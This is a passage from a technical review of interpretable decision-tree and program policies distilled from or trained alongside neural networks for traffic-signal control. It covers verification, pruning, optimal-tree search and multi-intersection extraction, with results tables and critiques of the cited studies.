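In the first row, rule 1 is closer than rule 3, which is 3.5 vehicles away. In the second row, reaching rule 2 would require both counts to be wrong at once, by 1.5 vehicles on the side road and 2.5 on the main road, so the distance to rule 2 is the larger value, 2.5. The third state is right at a threshold, where one missed vehicle changes the signal. Every tree with more than one action has such states, and they matter only if the wrong choice there has serious consequences.

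If the tree also tests waiting times, an ε of 2.5 would allow errors of up to 2.5 vehicles and 2.5 seconds, so the engineer should first divide each variable by the error its detector typically makes. A stuck detector produces a much larger error and needs the separate check with a fixed input. Robustness also doesn't guarantee good control, since a tree that always gives green to the main road is perfectly robust.

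For the 769-node Pong tree, the calculation took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states, and ε ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. Bastani and colleagues compared this with Reluplex, a program that verifies neural networks. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. It also located ε only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. The comparison is slightly indirect because the teacher played from screen images, so Bastani and colleagues trained a second network on the tree's inputs for Reluplex to check. The calculation takes longer for larger trees, and DAgger's 7,967-node tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

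### A losing case that fifty perfect games missed

A robustness check shows whether the action would change, but not whether it leads to a good outcome. Proving something about outcomes also requires a model of how the system responds. Bastani and colleagues did not have the equations of Atari Pong, so they wrote a simplified version in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle at the bottom. Their tree for this game had 31 nodes and averaged the maximum score of 250 steps over 50 games.

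The VIPER paper aims to prove that the paddle never misses the ball. Because a game has no fixed end, the proof uses a statement that can be applied repeatedly: if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. The paper expresses the ball's motion and the tree's rules as linear equations and inequalities for each step, then uses the Z3 solver to search for a starting position that violates the statement. If no such position exists, the paddle never misses.

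Z3 found a counterexample: when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The neural network did not lose from that position, so extracting the tree from the neural network introduced at least this fault. Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other positions from which the network would lose.

They looked at the losing case and found a region where the tree's action was clearly poor. Adding one question at the top of the tree, with a safer action for that region, removed the fault. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. After each repair they ran the solver again, and it proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

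An engineer can use either kind of repair on a signal. One option is to add a check at the top of the invented tree that gives the side road green if its first driver has waited more than 90 seconds. Or the engineer can leave the tree unchanged and enforce a waiting limit in the signal logic, which is more like lengthening the paddle.

It is essential to run the check again after a repair, because the repair can create a new fault. For example, a repair might give the side road green whenever the first driver there has waited more than 90 seconds. If more vehicles arrive on the side road than its green can discharge, the first driver will always have waited that long, and the main road will never get green. In a monotone formula, the corresponding edit is to raise a weight, and it needs the same check.

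Repairing the surrogate may also be impossible if the teacher lacks the required property. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a cart-pole tree would bring the pole back to rest, but neither the tree nor its teacher did so, because the reward was only for keeping the pole up. They had to copy a different controller that was designed to be stable. Similarly, a signal teacher trained to reduce average delay may not regularly serve short queues, and a more faithful copy of it would not fix this.

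### Why a limit on waiting needs a model of arrivals

An agency cannot prove from the tree alone that no movement waits for ever, because the traffic determines which leaf applies. Under rule 3, ten drivers on the side road wait as long as the main road has at least seven vehicles. If nothing restricts the arrivals, a solver will find a counterexample in which the main road has seven vehicles at every step and the side road waits for ever.

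The engineer therefore has to state what traffic is possible. For instance, the engineer could assume that between zero and three vehicles arrive on each road every five seconds, and that the main road drops to six or fewer vehicles at least once every two minutes. If the side road has five or more vehicles, rule 2 then applies within two minutes. This proof holds only when traffic meets the assumptions, which it may not after a football match. If the assumptions allow more traffic than the intersection can serve, no controller can keep the waits short.

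The signal logic can guarantee a green with fewer assumptions. A rule that gives the next green to the movement that has waited longest, once its wait exceeds a limit, ensures that every movement is eventually served. A maximum green time doesn't ensure this when there are more than two phase combinations, because a tree can alternate between two of them and ignore the others without ever reaching the maximum. Even with a guaranteed green, whether the twentieth car in the queue clears the intersection still depends on how many others arrive.

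Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, give an example of formal verification in a random environment. They distilled neural networks that steer a team of drones on a 20 by 20 grid into decision trees, then analyzed the trees with PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of an event in a random model. For five drones, the calculated probability of a collision was 0.3 percent, below their limit of 1 percent. The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The whole calculation took 52 minutes.

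Much of this result depends on how the other drones behave, which Farooq and Iqbal estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. An agency would similarly have to estimate arrivals from vehicle counts. Farooq and Iqbal expect the collision figure to rise to about 0.8 percent if the calculation uses a range for each estimated probability instead of a single value. A traffic study should report the more cautious figure calculated from ranges. For seven drones, they also claim that accumulated estimation errors of up to 1.68 percentage points would leave the total well below 1 percent, which is arithmetically impossible.

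The proof applies to the trees, and transferring it to the networks is much harder. The trees disagreed with the networks in 2.1 percent of states. Over a run of 200 steps, Farooq and Iqbal's bound adds 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 to the probability of a collision, so the bound is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. They simulated the networks instead and found safety figures within 0.6 percentage points of the trees'. An agency that installs the tree itself does not need to transfer the proof.

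### Following one decision and knowing the whole tree

Software can verify trees far too large for a person to check, such as Farooq and Iqbal's, which had about 1,800 questions for each drone. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) object that VIPER's policies are transparent but have too many rules to be interpretable. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) require a policy to be compact enough for a person to simulate, meaning to work out its action without a computer.

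This objection applies more to some uses than others. The drone trees were 15 levels deep, so explaining a single decision means following at most 15 tests, which is tedious but possible. Understanding what a tree does in general means understanding roughly 1,800 leaves. An engineer answering a complaint only needs to explain one decision, while one who signs off the controller or edits it needs something closer to a general understanding.

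For audits, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the 8 to 15 nodes on the paths to leaves where collisions are likely. A traffic engineer could similarly print only the paths to leaves that give a particular left turn a green. Extracting only the leaves with harmful actions would miss a movement that never gets green, because the tree has no leaf for it.

Kohler and colleagues kept their trees small by letting each split test the difference between two variables, and they turned each tree into a short Python program that a person can edit. With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games, whereas trees with single-variable splits scored far below the teachers even when they were large. In Pong, they also found no size advantage for VIPER's weighting over plain DAgger. They used a different version of the game and different splits from Bastani and colleagues,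 so the results do not directly conflict, but the tenfold reduction in tree size that Bastani and colleagues reported may not be general.

### Pruning and the price of a smaller tree

Ringer and Tokic start with a tree of up to 1,024 leaves and remove the parts it uses least:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and accept the change if the reward stays above a minimum.
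4. If the reward falls below it, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
5. Merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action, and repeat.

A record lists each accepted change with the reward measured after it, so an auditor can see how much each simplification lowered the reward. The minimum allows a small loss per change and a larger loss overall. If the average delay starts at 30 seconds and the tolerance is 5 percent per change and 20 percent overall, the first change could raise the delay to 31.5 seconds, the next to 33, and later ones to at most 36.

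In a simulated moon landing with continuous engine power, the results were uneven:

| Leaves | Average reward | Standard deviation | Share of teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 | 63.9% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126, so an engineer should look at the whole record instead of stopping at the first drop. But the rewards vary so much between landings that the engineer would need about 65 test landings per tree to distinguish these two with 95 percent confidence.

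Pruning the least-visited branches is risky for a signal, because one of them may serve a left turn with little traffic. Losing that branch would barely lower the average reward, so the engineer should also reject any change that raises the longest wait on any movement above a limit.

*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee. The program takes a complete model of a system and an allowed loss ε, and returns a small tree whose expected result is within ε of the best possible. It leaves out states the controller never reaches and choices that make no difference. It also prunes the tree, recalculating the exact result after each cut instead of estimating it from test runs.

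One example is a robot that has to reach a repair site on a hillside without hitting obstacles, and slips downhill 10 percent of the time. An exact tree for the best policy had 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant choices reduced it to 21. Allowing the probability of success to fall by 0.001 reduced it to five, with the robot going up to the top edge, then right, then down. Over 38 test problems, the number of trees with at most 15 nodes rose from 15 when no loss was allowed to 30 when a loss of 0.01 was allowed.

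Traffic signals probably need larger trees than these. In 18 of the problems, the tree shrank to a single node, so the controller always takes one action when it is available and otherwise picks at random. A signal can choose any of its phase combinations at any time, so a single node would give one of them a permanent green.

The need for a complete model is a bigger obstacle. Most of the test problems had between 40,000 and 500,000 states, while eight lanes with 0 to 20 vehicles each already have about 38 billion combinations. Using only four queue levels per lane and four possible signal displays reduces this to a manageable 262,144, but the guarantee applies to this coarse model and not to the street. The guarantee also concerns the expected result from the starting state, so the program may still perform poorly in rare situations.

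### Whether people understand the trees

The number of leaves is only a proxy for how well people understand a tree. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a larger tree with familiar variables may be easier to read than a smaller one, and they recommend user studies. They also write that studies with human subjects have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies, but they cite two general works on interpretability for this, one of which is labeled a position paper in its title.

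Qian and colleagues showed 50 participants four situations from Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to work out which action a tree would choose. The researchers recorded the answers and how long they took, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The paper plots these results but does not discuss the numbers in its text, and concludes that the method preserves human comprehension and trust.

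That conclusion goes further than the study allows. No comparison group worked with another kind of policy, so the results cannot show that a tree is easier to understand than the alternatives. The study's questions list values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, but the printed tree starts by testing whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Nobody could follow that tree using only the listed values. The features also have no everyday meaning, because a neural network computed them from the screen.

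For traffic signals, the study participants should be the engineers who will maintain the tree, and the variables should be queues and waiting times. Asking the engineers to find a planted fault, such as a left turn that never gets a green light, would test something they need to do. A trust rating is a weaker measure, since an engineer may trust a faulty tree because it looks simple.

### Questioning the network instead

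An agency can also let the neural network control the signals and use software to answer questions about its choices. *Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation* (Wollenstein-Betech, Muise and colleagues, 2020) presents such a tool for a deep Q-network at a simulated four-way intersection. The network had five hidden layers of 400 units. Every ten seconds it chose one of four phase combinations, based on which cells of the approach roads contained a vehicle.

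The tool records pairs of states and actions and treats each pair as a logical statement, such as "cell 1 occupied, cell 2 empty, east–west green". It then compiles these statements into a graph of "and" and "or" nodes. Because the branches of an "or" node never overlap and the branches of an "and" node share no variables, a program can count matching cases quickly by adding at "or" nodes and multiplying at "and" nodes. Compiling may take a long time, but it happens only once.

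An engineer can then ask how likely the east–west left turn is to get green when a car is waiting at its stop line. The tool selects the recorded cases in which that cell is occupied and calculates the share in which the turn gets green. If the turn gets green in three of four matching cases, the answer is 75 percent.

In a plain logical encoding, each distinct case counts once, however often it occurred, so an engineer who reads the 75 percent as a share of time could be badly misled. If the fourth case occurred 100 times and the other three once each, the turn got green in 3 of 103 decisions, or about 3 percent.

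The answers also cover only the recorded states. With ten cells for each of eight movements, there are 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) possible states, so even a million records cover a tiny fraction of them. The tool can therefore find a case in which the network neglected a left turn, but it cannot prove that no such case exists. In a tree, fixing an input removes the branches that no longer apply, and the remaining branches cover every state with that input value.

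Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues note that most earlier attempts to explain learned signal controllers used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which calculates how much each input contributed to a single decision. It reveals the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the network's output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. Inputs not yet revealed take the values they usually have alongside the revealed ones.

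Suppose a network gives the side road green with an average probability of 0.30. The probability is 0.60 if only the side-road queue is known, 0.20 if only the main-road queue is known, and 0.50 if both are. The side-road queue adds 0.30 whether it becomes known first (0.60 − 0.30) or second (0.50 − 0.20), so its contribution is 0.30. The main-road queue lowers the probability by 0.10 in either order. Together they account for the change from 0.30 to 0.50.

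An engineer can use these numbers to check whether the network responds to the right traffic. If a side-road queue contributes almost nothing in any state, the network's decisions may not depend on it. Qian and colleagues found a similar pattern in Atari games, where every contribution was negligible for a network that always took the same action.

SHAP contributions do not show the queue length at which the signal would change. Kohler and colleagues make the same objection to importance maps, which show which inputs affect a decision but not how the network uses them. SHAP explains one state at a time, so reasonable explanations for a thousand states do not rule out a fault in the next. If either tool reveals a neglected turning lane, the engineer still has to retrain or override the network, because neither tool provides a rule to edit.

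## When one distilled tree is not enough: direct training and several intersections

A small tree that copies a neural network may perform worse than the best tree of the same size. VIPER labels every state with the teacher's action, and a strategy that works for a network with thousands of weights can fail badly when a tree with eight leaves reproduces only parts of it. Some researchers therefore train trees or short programs directly on the reward, without a teacher. Trees extracted one at a time also may not work well together when several signals affect each other's traffic.

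### A strategy that does not fit into a small tree

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* includes a simple driving task that shows the problem. A car travels 50 units along a three-lane road and earns one point per unit. Lane 1 is smooth but earns the car 10 percent less. Potholes lie 1 to 2 units apart, each in lane 2 or lane 3 at random, and the car loses 5 points for each one it hits. The car moves 0.5 to 1 unit per decision, and its only input is its position.

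At most one pothole is ever within reach, so a network that has learned all their positions can always choose a clear lane and earn the full 50 points without using lane 1. With about 33 potholes, it changes lanes about 16 times, so a decision tree that copies it exactly needs about 17 leaves.

A tree with one question has two leaves. If it copies the network, each leaf outputs lane 2 or lane 3, and the car hits about half the potholes and scores roughly −30 points in total. A tree that always stays in lane 1 scores 45. VIPER cannot find that tree from a perfect teacher, because no state in its data is labeled "lane 1".

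The equivalent at an intersection would be a phase combination that the network never chooses because some other combination is always slightly better. That combination might be the safest choice for a tree too small to distinguish when each of the others is best.

### Learning which questions to ask

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* avoids copying by turning the tree's questions into actions. For a signal, its method, CUSTARD, would work as follows.

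1. Before each decision, the controller knows only the possible range of every variable, for example 0 to 20 vehicles on the side road.
2. It can ask a question, such as whether the side road has more than 10 vehicles, for a small penalty. If the answer is yes, the known range shrinks to 10 to 20.
3. When it has asked enough, it gives green to a phase combination. The simulator carries this out, and all ranges return to their full width.

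A neural network learns to choose between questions and actions using only the ranges as input. The same ranges always lead to the same question or action, so a program can convert the network's whole behaviour into a tree without loss. A second network, which takes the full state as input, helps to estimate values during training.

The method can use different learning algorithms. The table gives averages over 50 trials on the pothole road and on a production task, in which the controller has to make items in the right order. Every version came close to the best possible reward on the production task.

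| Method | Production task, depth | Pothole road, reward | Pothole road, depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, DQN teacher | 5.7 | 46.3 | 6.0 |
| VIPER, exact teacher | 6.0 | 46.3 | 9.2 |
| CUSTARD with DQN | 4.3 | 46.9 | 5.4 |
| CUSTARD with PPO | 4.2 | 45.4 | 1.0 |
| CUSTARD with a nearest-neighbour learner | 3.9 | 49.2 | 9.7 |

With PPO, a tree with about one level of questions scored within a point of VIPER's much deeper trees, probably by staying in lane 1 nearly everywhere. When the researchers limited the depth, CUSTARD's trees consistently scored higher than VIPER's on this road. However, the researchers designed the road so that pruning the best large tree would not produce the best small one, and its state has only one variable. The result shows that copying can fail in this way, but not how often it does.

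### Proving that no better tree exists

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* calculates the best tree of a given depth. Its method, OMDT (optimal MDP decision trees), needs a complete model of the task, including the probability of every transition. OMDT formulates the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables can only be 0 or 1.

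The central variable, x(s, a), measures how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The solver maximises Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), where r is the expected reward, under these constraints:

- The visits to each state must match the runs that start there plus the discounted arrivals from other states.
- Each node must select one variable and one threshold.
- Each leaf must select one action.
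- x(s, a) must be zero unless the leaf that s reaches selects a.

The solver keeps finding better trees while lowering an upper bound on the reward that any tree of a given depth could achieve. When the best tree's reward equals that bound, the solver has proved that no better tree of that depth exists.

The experiments compared OMDT with VIPER, which was given a perfect teacher, on 13 small tasks using trees of depth 3, which have at most eight leaves. After two hours of computing, OMDT scored higher than VIPER on eight tasks, the same on three and lower on two. The scores below are scaled so that random actions score 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1.

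| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger hunting an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Traffic intersection | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

On the frozen lake, a player has to reach a goal on slippery ice without falling into holes. The teacher often crosses the right-hand side of the map. VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves to copy the teacher there, although the tree itself never got that far, and too few leaves remained to avoid holes on the left. A larger tree did not help, as VIPER scored 0.30 at depth 2 and 0.19 at depths 3 and 4.

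The XOR result has a different cause. The right action depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds, so a question about either condition alone gives almost no information about the action. A two-level tree can represent the teacher perfectly, but CART does not find this tree because it adds one question at a time. A better tree-fitting program could therefore solve this task while still copying the teacher.

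The traffic task is a toy model with two roads, room for five cars on each and a choice between keeping and switching the green. VIPER and OMDT both scored 0.98 at depth 2 and 1.00 at depth 4. Copying therefore lost almost no performance on the one task that resembles signal control, though a real intersection has many more variables and phase combinations.

OMDT cannot currently handle such an intersection. The solver needed about 20 minutes to prove its depth-3 tree optimal for the toy model's 361 states. On tic-tac-toe, it ran out of time at depth 3 and returned a worse tree than at depth 2. The coarse eight-lane model in the previous section has 262,144 states. With four actions and a depth-3 tree, it would need nearly 12 million constraints, compared with 9,762 for the toy intersection.

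### Improving a tree step by step

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) replaced the exact calculation with trial and error in a simulator. Its method, Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), adapts PPO to trees.

1. Start with a single leaf that chooses every action with equal probability.
2. Let the current tree make 10,000 decisions.
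3. Use a neural network to estimate whether each action turned out better or worse than expected, and raise or lower its target probability in that state accordingly.
4. Fit a new tree to these targets, and keep it only if it improves the estimated objective.
5. Repeat this 1,500 times. Every tenth round, test a version of the tree in which each leaf always takes its most probable action, and return the best of these at the end.

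Ordinary gradient training cannot adjust a tree's thresholds, because a small change in a threshold either leaves the chosen action unchanged or switches it to another. DTPO calculates gradients for the action probabilities and uses a tree-fitting program to set the thresholds.

Vos and Verwer tested trees with up to 16 leaves on 17 tasks, with three training runs per method. VIPER, which copied a DQN, had the higher average on ten tasks and DTPO on seven, although several differences are small. On a slightly different version of the toy traffic task, VIPER scored 28.2, DTPO 26.3 and the DQN 29.8. VIPER's lead over DTPO could be due to chance, given standard errors of 0.8 and 0.7, but this result is no reason to abandon copying. An ordinary PPO network scored −37.2 on the same task, so the choice of learning method mattered far more than whether the policy was a tree or a network.

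DTPO's clearest advantage is that it needs no teacher. On a three-dimensional navigation task, the DQN and the VIPER tree copied from it both scored 0, while DTPO scored 49.3. Tic-tac-toe is better evidence for the objection to copying, because the DQN scored a nearly perfect 0.98, but VIPER's tree scored only 0.67, below DTPO's 0.86.

The evidence from the frozen lake now looks weaker. On the same 12 × 12 map, VIPER's 16-leaf trees scored 0.62, close to the DQN's 0.64, while DTPO scored 0.15. VIPER's earlier depth-4 trees could also have 16 leaves, so the number of leaves alone cannot explain their poor results. The two studies also used different scoring and different teachers, and the later trees could have more splits in one branch.

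Chen and colleagues write that direct training methods suffer from unstable training and loss of performance. DTPO fits each new tree from scratch to the latest batch of decisions, so the new tree can lose behaviour that the batch does not cover. Vos and Verwer therefore recommend large batches, and acknowledge that the method can get stuck on a mediocre policy. At one decision every five seconds, 1,500 batches of 10,000 decisions represent almost two and a half years of simulated traffic at a signal. VIPER used about as many simulated steps overall, but two-thirds of them went into training the DQN, which an agency may already have.

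### π-Light's search for short programs

*π-Light* applies direct training to traffic signals, with short programs instead of trees. It searches for the few lines of code that calculate a priority v for each pair of an incoming lane and the outgoing lane it feeds. The rest of the program, which is fixed, adds up the priorities in each phase combination and gives green to the combination with the highest total.

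These lines can use three counts for either lane: all vehicles, waiting vehicles, and vehicles within a chosen distance of the intersection. An instruction adds one of these counts to v or subtracts it, with or without a multiplier. "If" and "else" can make an instruction depend on whether a count is above or below a threshold. A sequence can have at most six elements, and conditions can be nested at most two deep. To keep the programs easy to read, the language excludes products of two counts, which the later *SymLight* formulas allow.

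The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. This tree records the search, and each node is a complete control program.

1. Starting from the empty program, move repeatedly to the variant with the highest value of r + C√(ln N / n). Here r is the best reward found from that variant so far, n is how often the search has visited it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and C is 0.5.
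2. Make a random edit to the program, such as adding an instruction or a multiplier, or putting an instruction inside an "if".
3. Let the new program control the simulated traffic. The reward is 1 divided by the average travel time. If the program contains adjustable numbers, a separate optimiser tries 4 to 10 settings.
4. Pass the reward back to all the programs from which this one descends, each of which keeps the highest reward it has received.

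The square-root term favours variants that the search has rarely tried, perhaps too strongly here. If travel time is in seconds, programs with averages of 90 and 120 seconds have rewards of 0.011 and 0.008. A variant with 50 of its parent's 100 visits gets a bonus of 0.15, which is much larger than the difference between those rewards. Unless the code rescales the reward, the search tries variants almost evenly and relies on keeping the best program it happens to find.

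For one Hangzhou intersection, the best program adds the number of vehicles waiting on the incoming lane to the number of all vehicles within 150 metres. If the outgoing lane holds more than 12 vehicles, the program subtracts the number of vehicles on that lane. With 6 vehicles waiting and 9 within 150 metres, the priority v is 15 when the outgoing lane holds 12 vehicles and 2 when it holds 13. The drop is abrupt but in the right direction, since a full road ahead should lower the priority.

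In the Manhattan program, an extra vehicle can reduce the points an incoming lane contributes. If the lane has more than ten vehicles, the program counts only those that are waiting; otherwise it counts all vehicles within 200 metres. Ten approaching vehicles therefore contribute 10 points, but if an eleventh arrives while all are still moving, they contribute none. An engineer can find this fault by reading the program and correct it by changing one line.

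### Results in other cities

The experiments simulated recorded traffic from five cities in CityFlow, with ten runs per network. Each run shifted departures by up to a minute. The table gives average travel times in seconds. The last column is for programs trained at a single Hangzhou intersection and used elsewhere without retraining.

| Network (number of signals) | Max-pressure | Best neural controller | π-Light | π-Light, trained in Hangzhou |
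|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou 1 (1) | 121 | 103 | 91 | – |
| Hangzhou 2 (1) | 139 | 121 | 119 | 120 |
| Los Angeles (4) | 588 | 490 | 437 | 478 |
| Atlanta (5) | 261 | 248 | 231 | 240 |
| Jinan (12) | 340 | 295 | 275 | 278 |
| Manhattan (48) | 316 | 196 | 204 | 209 |

The programs beat every neural controller on five of the six networks. Their advantage was much larger when the controllers were moved to another city. The best neural controller trained at Hangzhou 2 took 328 seconds in Atlanta, 404 in Jinan, 739 in Los Angeles and 893 in Manhattan, all worse than max-pressure. A four-line program probably transfers so well because it has little room to memorise one intersection's traffic.

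Part of the advantage may come from the objective. The search scored each program by the average travel time of all vehicles, while neural controllers usually learn from local substitutes such as pressure. The comparison includes no tree extracted with VIPER, so it cannot show whether direct search produces better readable policies than copying. *π-Light* attributes the lower performance of DRSQ to its fixed formula, but Ault and colleagues' CMA-ES results suggest that the training was a bigger cause.

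The programs also have no input for the current signal display, and the simulation imposed only 3 seconds of yellow per change, so the programs might switch too often on a real street.

### Why separate trees may work badly together

All signals in a *π-Light* network run the same program. If each signal has its own neural network instead, an agency could extract a tree from each one. The simplest way to do this, which *MAVIPER* calls IVIPER, is to run VIPER for one signal at a time while the neural networks keep operating all the others.

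Suppose signal A releases a platoon that reaches signal B 20 seconds later, and B's teacher has learned to start the green at that moment. A's tree has too few leaves to copy the timing exactly and releases the platoon 10 seconds late. B's tree learned from traffic that A's teacher had released on time, so it may end the green just as the platoon arrives. Each tree could pass a test in which the other signal still uses its neural network, but the two trees could cause long queues when they run together.

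MAVIPER, the joint method, changes three things. It collects new states while all the trees are in control, so each tree encounters the others' mistakes. It also weights a state for controller i by the average, over the possible actions of the other controllers, of

Q_i(teacher's action, others' actions) − min Q_i(any action, others' actions).

IVIPER calculates this difference only for the actions the other teachers would take. For example, a wrong choice at A may lose 2 points if B keeps its green, as B's teacher would, and 20 points if B switches. IVIPER gives the state a weight of 2. If MAVIPER averages equally over B's two actions, the weight is 11, so training A's tree puts more emphasis on states where a mistake at B would make a mistake at A worse.

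MAVIPER grows the trees together, one level at a time. Before it adds a question to one tree, it predicts what every finished tree would do in each training state. It removes the states in which too few trees would match their teachers, since one correct action may achieve little if the others are wrong. Training then focuses on situations the trees can handle together. For traffic signals, this filtering might also remove useful examples, such as a queue that one intersection has to clear because of a mistake at another.

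The MAVIPER study tested the method in three simple games of moving points, none of which involves traffic. MAVIPER and IVIPER usually performed about equally well when one player on the team used a tree and the other players used neural networks, but they differed when the whole team used trees. In one game, two defenders have to cover two targets so that an opponent cannot tell which is the real one. Against a range of opponents, IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33 percent of games and MAVIPER's in about 77 percent. IVIPER's two trees mostly based their decisions on the same target, while MAVIPER's usually divided the targets between them.

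### Joint extraction on two road corridors

The advantage did not carry over when Chen and colleagues tested both methods on traffic. They used SUMO models of three signals in Cologne and seven in Ingolstadt, and extracted trees of depth 4 from MPLight, which uses the same neural network at every signal. They repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives queue lengths with 95 percent confidence intervals.

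| Controller | Cologne | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 18.9 ± 2.5 | 23.0 ± 1.1 |
| Behaviour cloning | 137.7 ± 0.6 | 169.4 ± 5.3 |
| IVIPER | 22.1 ± 2.9 | 21.5 ± 2.1 |
| MAVIPER | 25.9 ± 5.2 | 24.3 ± 2.5 |
| HYDRAVIPER | 16.7 ± 1.5 | 19.8 ± 1.5 |

On Cologne's three signals, which handled 4,494 vehicles in a rush hour, behaviour cloning produced queues about seven times as long as the teacher's, although it had the same number of training runs as the other methods. This is much stronger evidence against learning only from the teacher's runs than Zhu and colleagues' test on a single intersection in light traffic.

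MAVIPER had the longest queues of the VIPER-based methods, but the intervals are too wide to show that it is worse than IVIPER. The separately extracted trees were not clearly worse than the teacher on either corridor. Poor coordination between trees therefore seems to have done less harm here than in the defenders' game, possibly because the signals' teachers did not coordinate closely.

HYDRAVIPER, Chen and colleagues' own method, coordinates the trees only through their training data. It averages the Q-values of all signals in a team and weights each state by the difference in this average between the teachers' joint action and the worst joint action. CART then fits each tree separately to the same selection of states. HYDRAVIPER also saves simulation time by concentrating test runs on the most promising sets of trees. In Cologne, extraction took 3.8 hours, compared with 9.4 for IVIPER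 and 10.4 for MAVIPER.

Its trees had clearly shorter queues than the teacher in Ingolstadt and than IVIPER's trees in Cologne. The differences from the teacher in Cologne and from IVIPER's trees in Ingolstadt could be due to chance. The tests included neither actuated control nor max-pressure, so they do not show how much the trees would improve on an installed controller.

The weighting also has a stronger form of VIPER's weakness, because it compares the teachers' choice with the case where every signal makes a terrible choice at once. Finding that case requires checking every joint action, and the seven Ingolstadt signals have 1,944 of them. Dividing the signals into two groups of neighbours cut this to 72 for the larger group and shortened the extraction by 20 percent, with no loss of performance.

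Chen and colleagues measured performance and computing time, but not whether anyone could understand the trees together. Seven trees of depth 4 can have a total of 112 leaves, and 48 trees, one for each signal in the Manhattan network, can have 768. A *π-Light* program for all 48 signals has only a few lines, but editing it changes every intersection at once.

An agency that keeps its neural networks can still use trees to study them. *MARLens* (2024), a visual tool for researchers who work with networks of learned signals, fits trees to the controllers for inspection only. The neural networks still choose the greens, so poor coordination between the trees cannot delay traffic. Since a tree can disagree with its neural network, an engineer who finds a suspicious rule should replay the situation with the neural network before changing anything.
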